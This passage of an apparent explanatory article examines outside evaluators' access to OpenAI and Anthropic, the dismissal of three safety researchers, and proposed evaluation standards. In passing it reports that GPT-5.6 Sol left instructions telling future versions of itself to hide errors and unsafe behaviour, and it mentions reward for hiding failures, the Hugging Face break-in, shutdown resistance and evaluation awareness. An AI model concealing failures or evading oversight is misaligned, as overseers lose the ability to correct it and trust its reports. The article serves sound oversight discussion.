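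Those records let Apollo investigate what caused a model's behavior. For example, if a model got a high reward for hiding a failed task from its overseers, Apollo could check whether later checkpoints hid failures more often. A test of the finished model might reveal the behavior but not how the model learned it.

Apollo can also talk to employees, but it can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Similar rules apply to redactions. These terms are better for readers than those of the summer exercise, when evaluators couldn't independently reveal that OpenAI had removed anything. But readers will still have to trust Apollo's judgement about evidence they can't see.

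### Altman's pledge and the critics

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* say the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

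If an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would discourage employees from reporting problems privately. In October, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

Access to internal messages might also have helped an evaluator connect the warning signs that separate OpenAI teams saw before the Hugging Face break-in.

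OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims.

The lack of standards explains why the terms differ so much, but not why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised, especially as Anthropic had agreed to something close to employee-level access a month earlier. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked credible partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to allow, but has not kept Altman's promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Both the praise and the criticism seem right, since the agreements give outsiders much more than a few days with a finished model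 but don't treat them like employees.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

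Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and said she could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

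OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. Its statement, published in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), describes a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' letter left out. The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It agreed with their recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

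OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* describes most outside commentators as siding with the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record, but that is not evidence about what the three did.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four organisations OpenAI chose in November. Their other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to check and could affect the new evaluations. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may share, without discussing the three cases.

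### Why outsiders want access during training

Tests just before release miss problems that arise during training or while employees are using a model. Apollo and others in the field consider this a serious weakness, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. OpenAI found such a problem in its training of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had begun leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

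The Hugging Face break-in is an even stronger example, because no pre-release test would have covered the internal research model behind most of it. Permanent outside observers might not have prevented the incident, though many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe they could have. Some of OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs and didn't act on them, and outsiders who knew less about the company's systems could easily have missed those signs.

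Evaluators can also use training records to judge whether a good test result means anything. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a test of whether a model resists being shut down. Only someone with access to the training data can find out whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test. An embedded evaluator could check OpenAI's claim that it didn't build training tasks to target its HoneyPot test.

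Apollo Research gives evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, as another reason for deeper access. If evaluators can examine a model's internal workings, they don't have to rely only on how it behaves in a test. Records of real use inside the company also help, because the model wasn't being tested, although it may have known that someone was monitoring it.

Developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn in a few months. Apollo Research accepts this but argues that detecting scheming requires different skills from building models. An outside organisation could bring together specialists with those skills to work with several developers. It could also examine secret material and publish only its conclusion. Apollo acknowledges that sharing specialists this way works only if such reviews become normal across the industry.

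### Why developers limit access

Evaluators who move between companies gain useful experience from each, but developers fear they will carry secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the precautions under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams at work and stopping evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second precaution would make Apollo's plan harder.

Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR for the same reason, although it says it generally tries to share such details, with internal approval, when a risk assessment requires them. Keeping the METR team apart from its colleagues also reduces the chance of leaks, but people who know about similar problems elsewhere may then be unable to recognise them at Anthropic.

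Each new organisation with access also gives attackers another target. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at METR in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but the incidents still show why a developer might insist that evaluators work in the developer's offices, on the developer's computers.

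Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees private test questions could train a model on them, even by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that arrangements have to protect both sides.

Evaluations also take up employees' time. METR thanked staff at all four companies in its pilot for substantial work on a process that had no template. Outsiders need help finding records and understanding internal tools, and that help often comes from the same safety researchers who are trying to fix problems. Standard procedures would reduce the time required, because companies wouldn't have to negotiate and build a new process for each evaluator.

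These reasons justify some limits, but the developer decides when they apply. The information a developer most wants to protect is often what an evaluator needs, as with the details Anthropic removed from METR's report on Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic's arrangement handles this conflict fairly well, because METR can see most of the evidence and object publicly to redactions.

### Who pays, and how many evaluators there are

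METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But developers give it free tokens and access to models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest and disclose those that remain.

Free access is valuable, and a developer can withdraw it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. METR and Redwood said their report on Hugging Face was influenced to some extent by concern that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, though they stood by their findings. Relying on donations alone can't make evaluators fully independent if the company they are assessing decides whether they can come back.

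Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but if it helps debug a training run and later reports on the result, it is partly judging its own work. Its findings therefore shouldn't count as an independent check in the same way as Apollo's or METR's.

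Anthropic requires that its evaluators own no part of the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. This is close to what evaluators ask for in their open letter on minimum conditions, which had more than 200 signatories by October. They also ask for protection from retaliation. Developers could partly meet that demand by agreeing not to cut off an evaluator's ordinary model access because of an unfavourable report.

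METR can now afford larger projects. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, enough to pay for about 37 laboratory trials like Active Site's. That sum isn't an annual budget, though, and METR also has to pay for many other kinds of work. Trained people are probably scarcer than money for this kind of evaluation.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and a process developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, leaving some areas unexamined.

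The number of transcripts supports his point. If a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 transcripts, evaluators would have to check about 30,000 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Six people would have to give up most of their other work to read that many, so they would probably need to rely on error-prone AI agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

Access to staff matters because employees can tell a small team where to look, which can work better than reading at random. An employee might point out in five minutes which training run behaved strangely. Apollo's team has 24 person-months in total, so a few conversations like that could greatly change what it finds.

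The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, argues that outside evaluators can add independent methods and special expertise to a company's safety work, but can't replace it.

### Proposed standards and legal duties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading American developers signed in September, includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. But the one-page accord doesn't specify how evaluators should work, so agreements as different as METR's and Goodfire's might both satisfy it.

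The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to use qualified outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators can weaken the duty.

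The code calls for appropriate access but leaves room for argument about what that means. Researchers have proposed three access levels to clarify this. At the first level, evaluators can only query the model and get minimal background information. The second adds partial access to the model's workings and substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. At the third, evaluators get full access to the model and comprehensive information. These levels would make the agreements easier to compare, but publication rights need a separate standard because an evaluator with full access could still need permission to publish.

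In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, proposed AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. Level 1 covers time-limited audits of particular systems. Level 4 requires continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Apollo's pilot falls far short of Level 4 because OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security reasons.

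Pooled funding could make evaluators less dependent on individual companies. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would choose and pay the evaluators. Developers would lose the power to choose their own reviewers, a power that Reuters' sources consider a threat to independence. They would still control access to their buildings and records unless a law or contract required them to grant it.

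California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. The state can also investigate through the courts. In November it sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, which none of the evaluators in the table can do.
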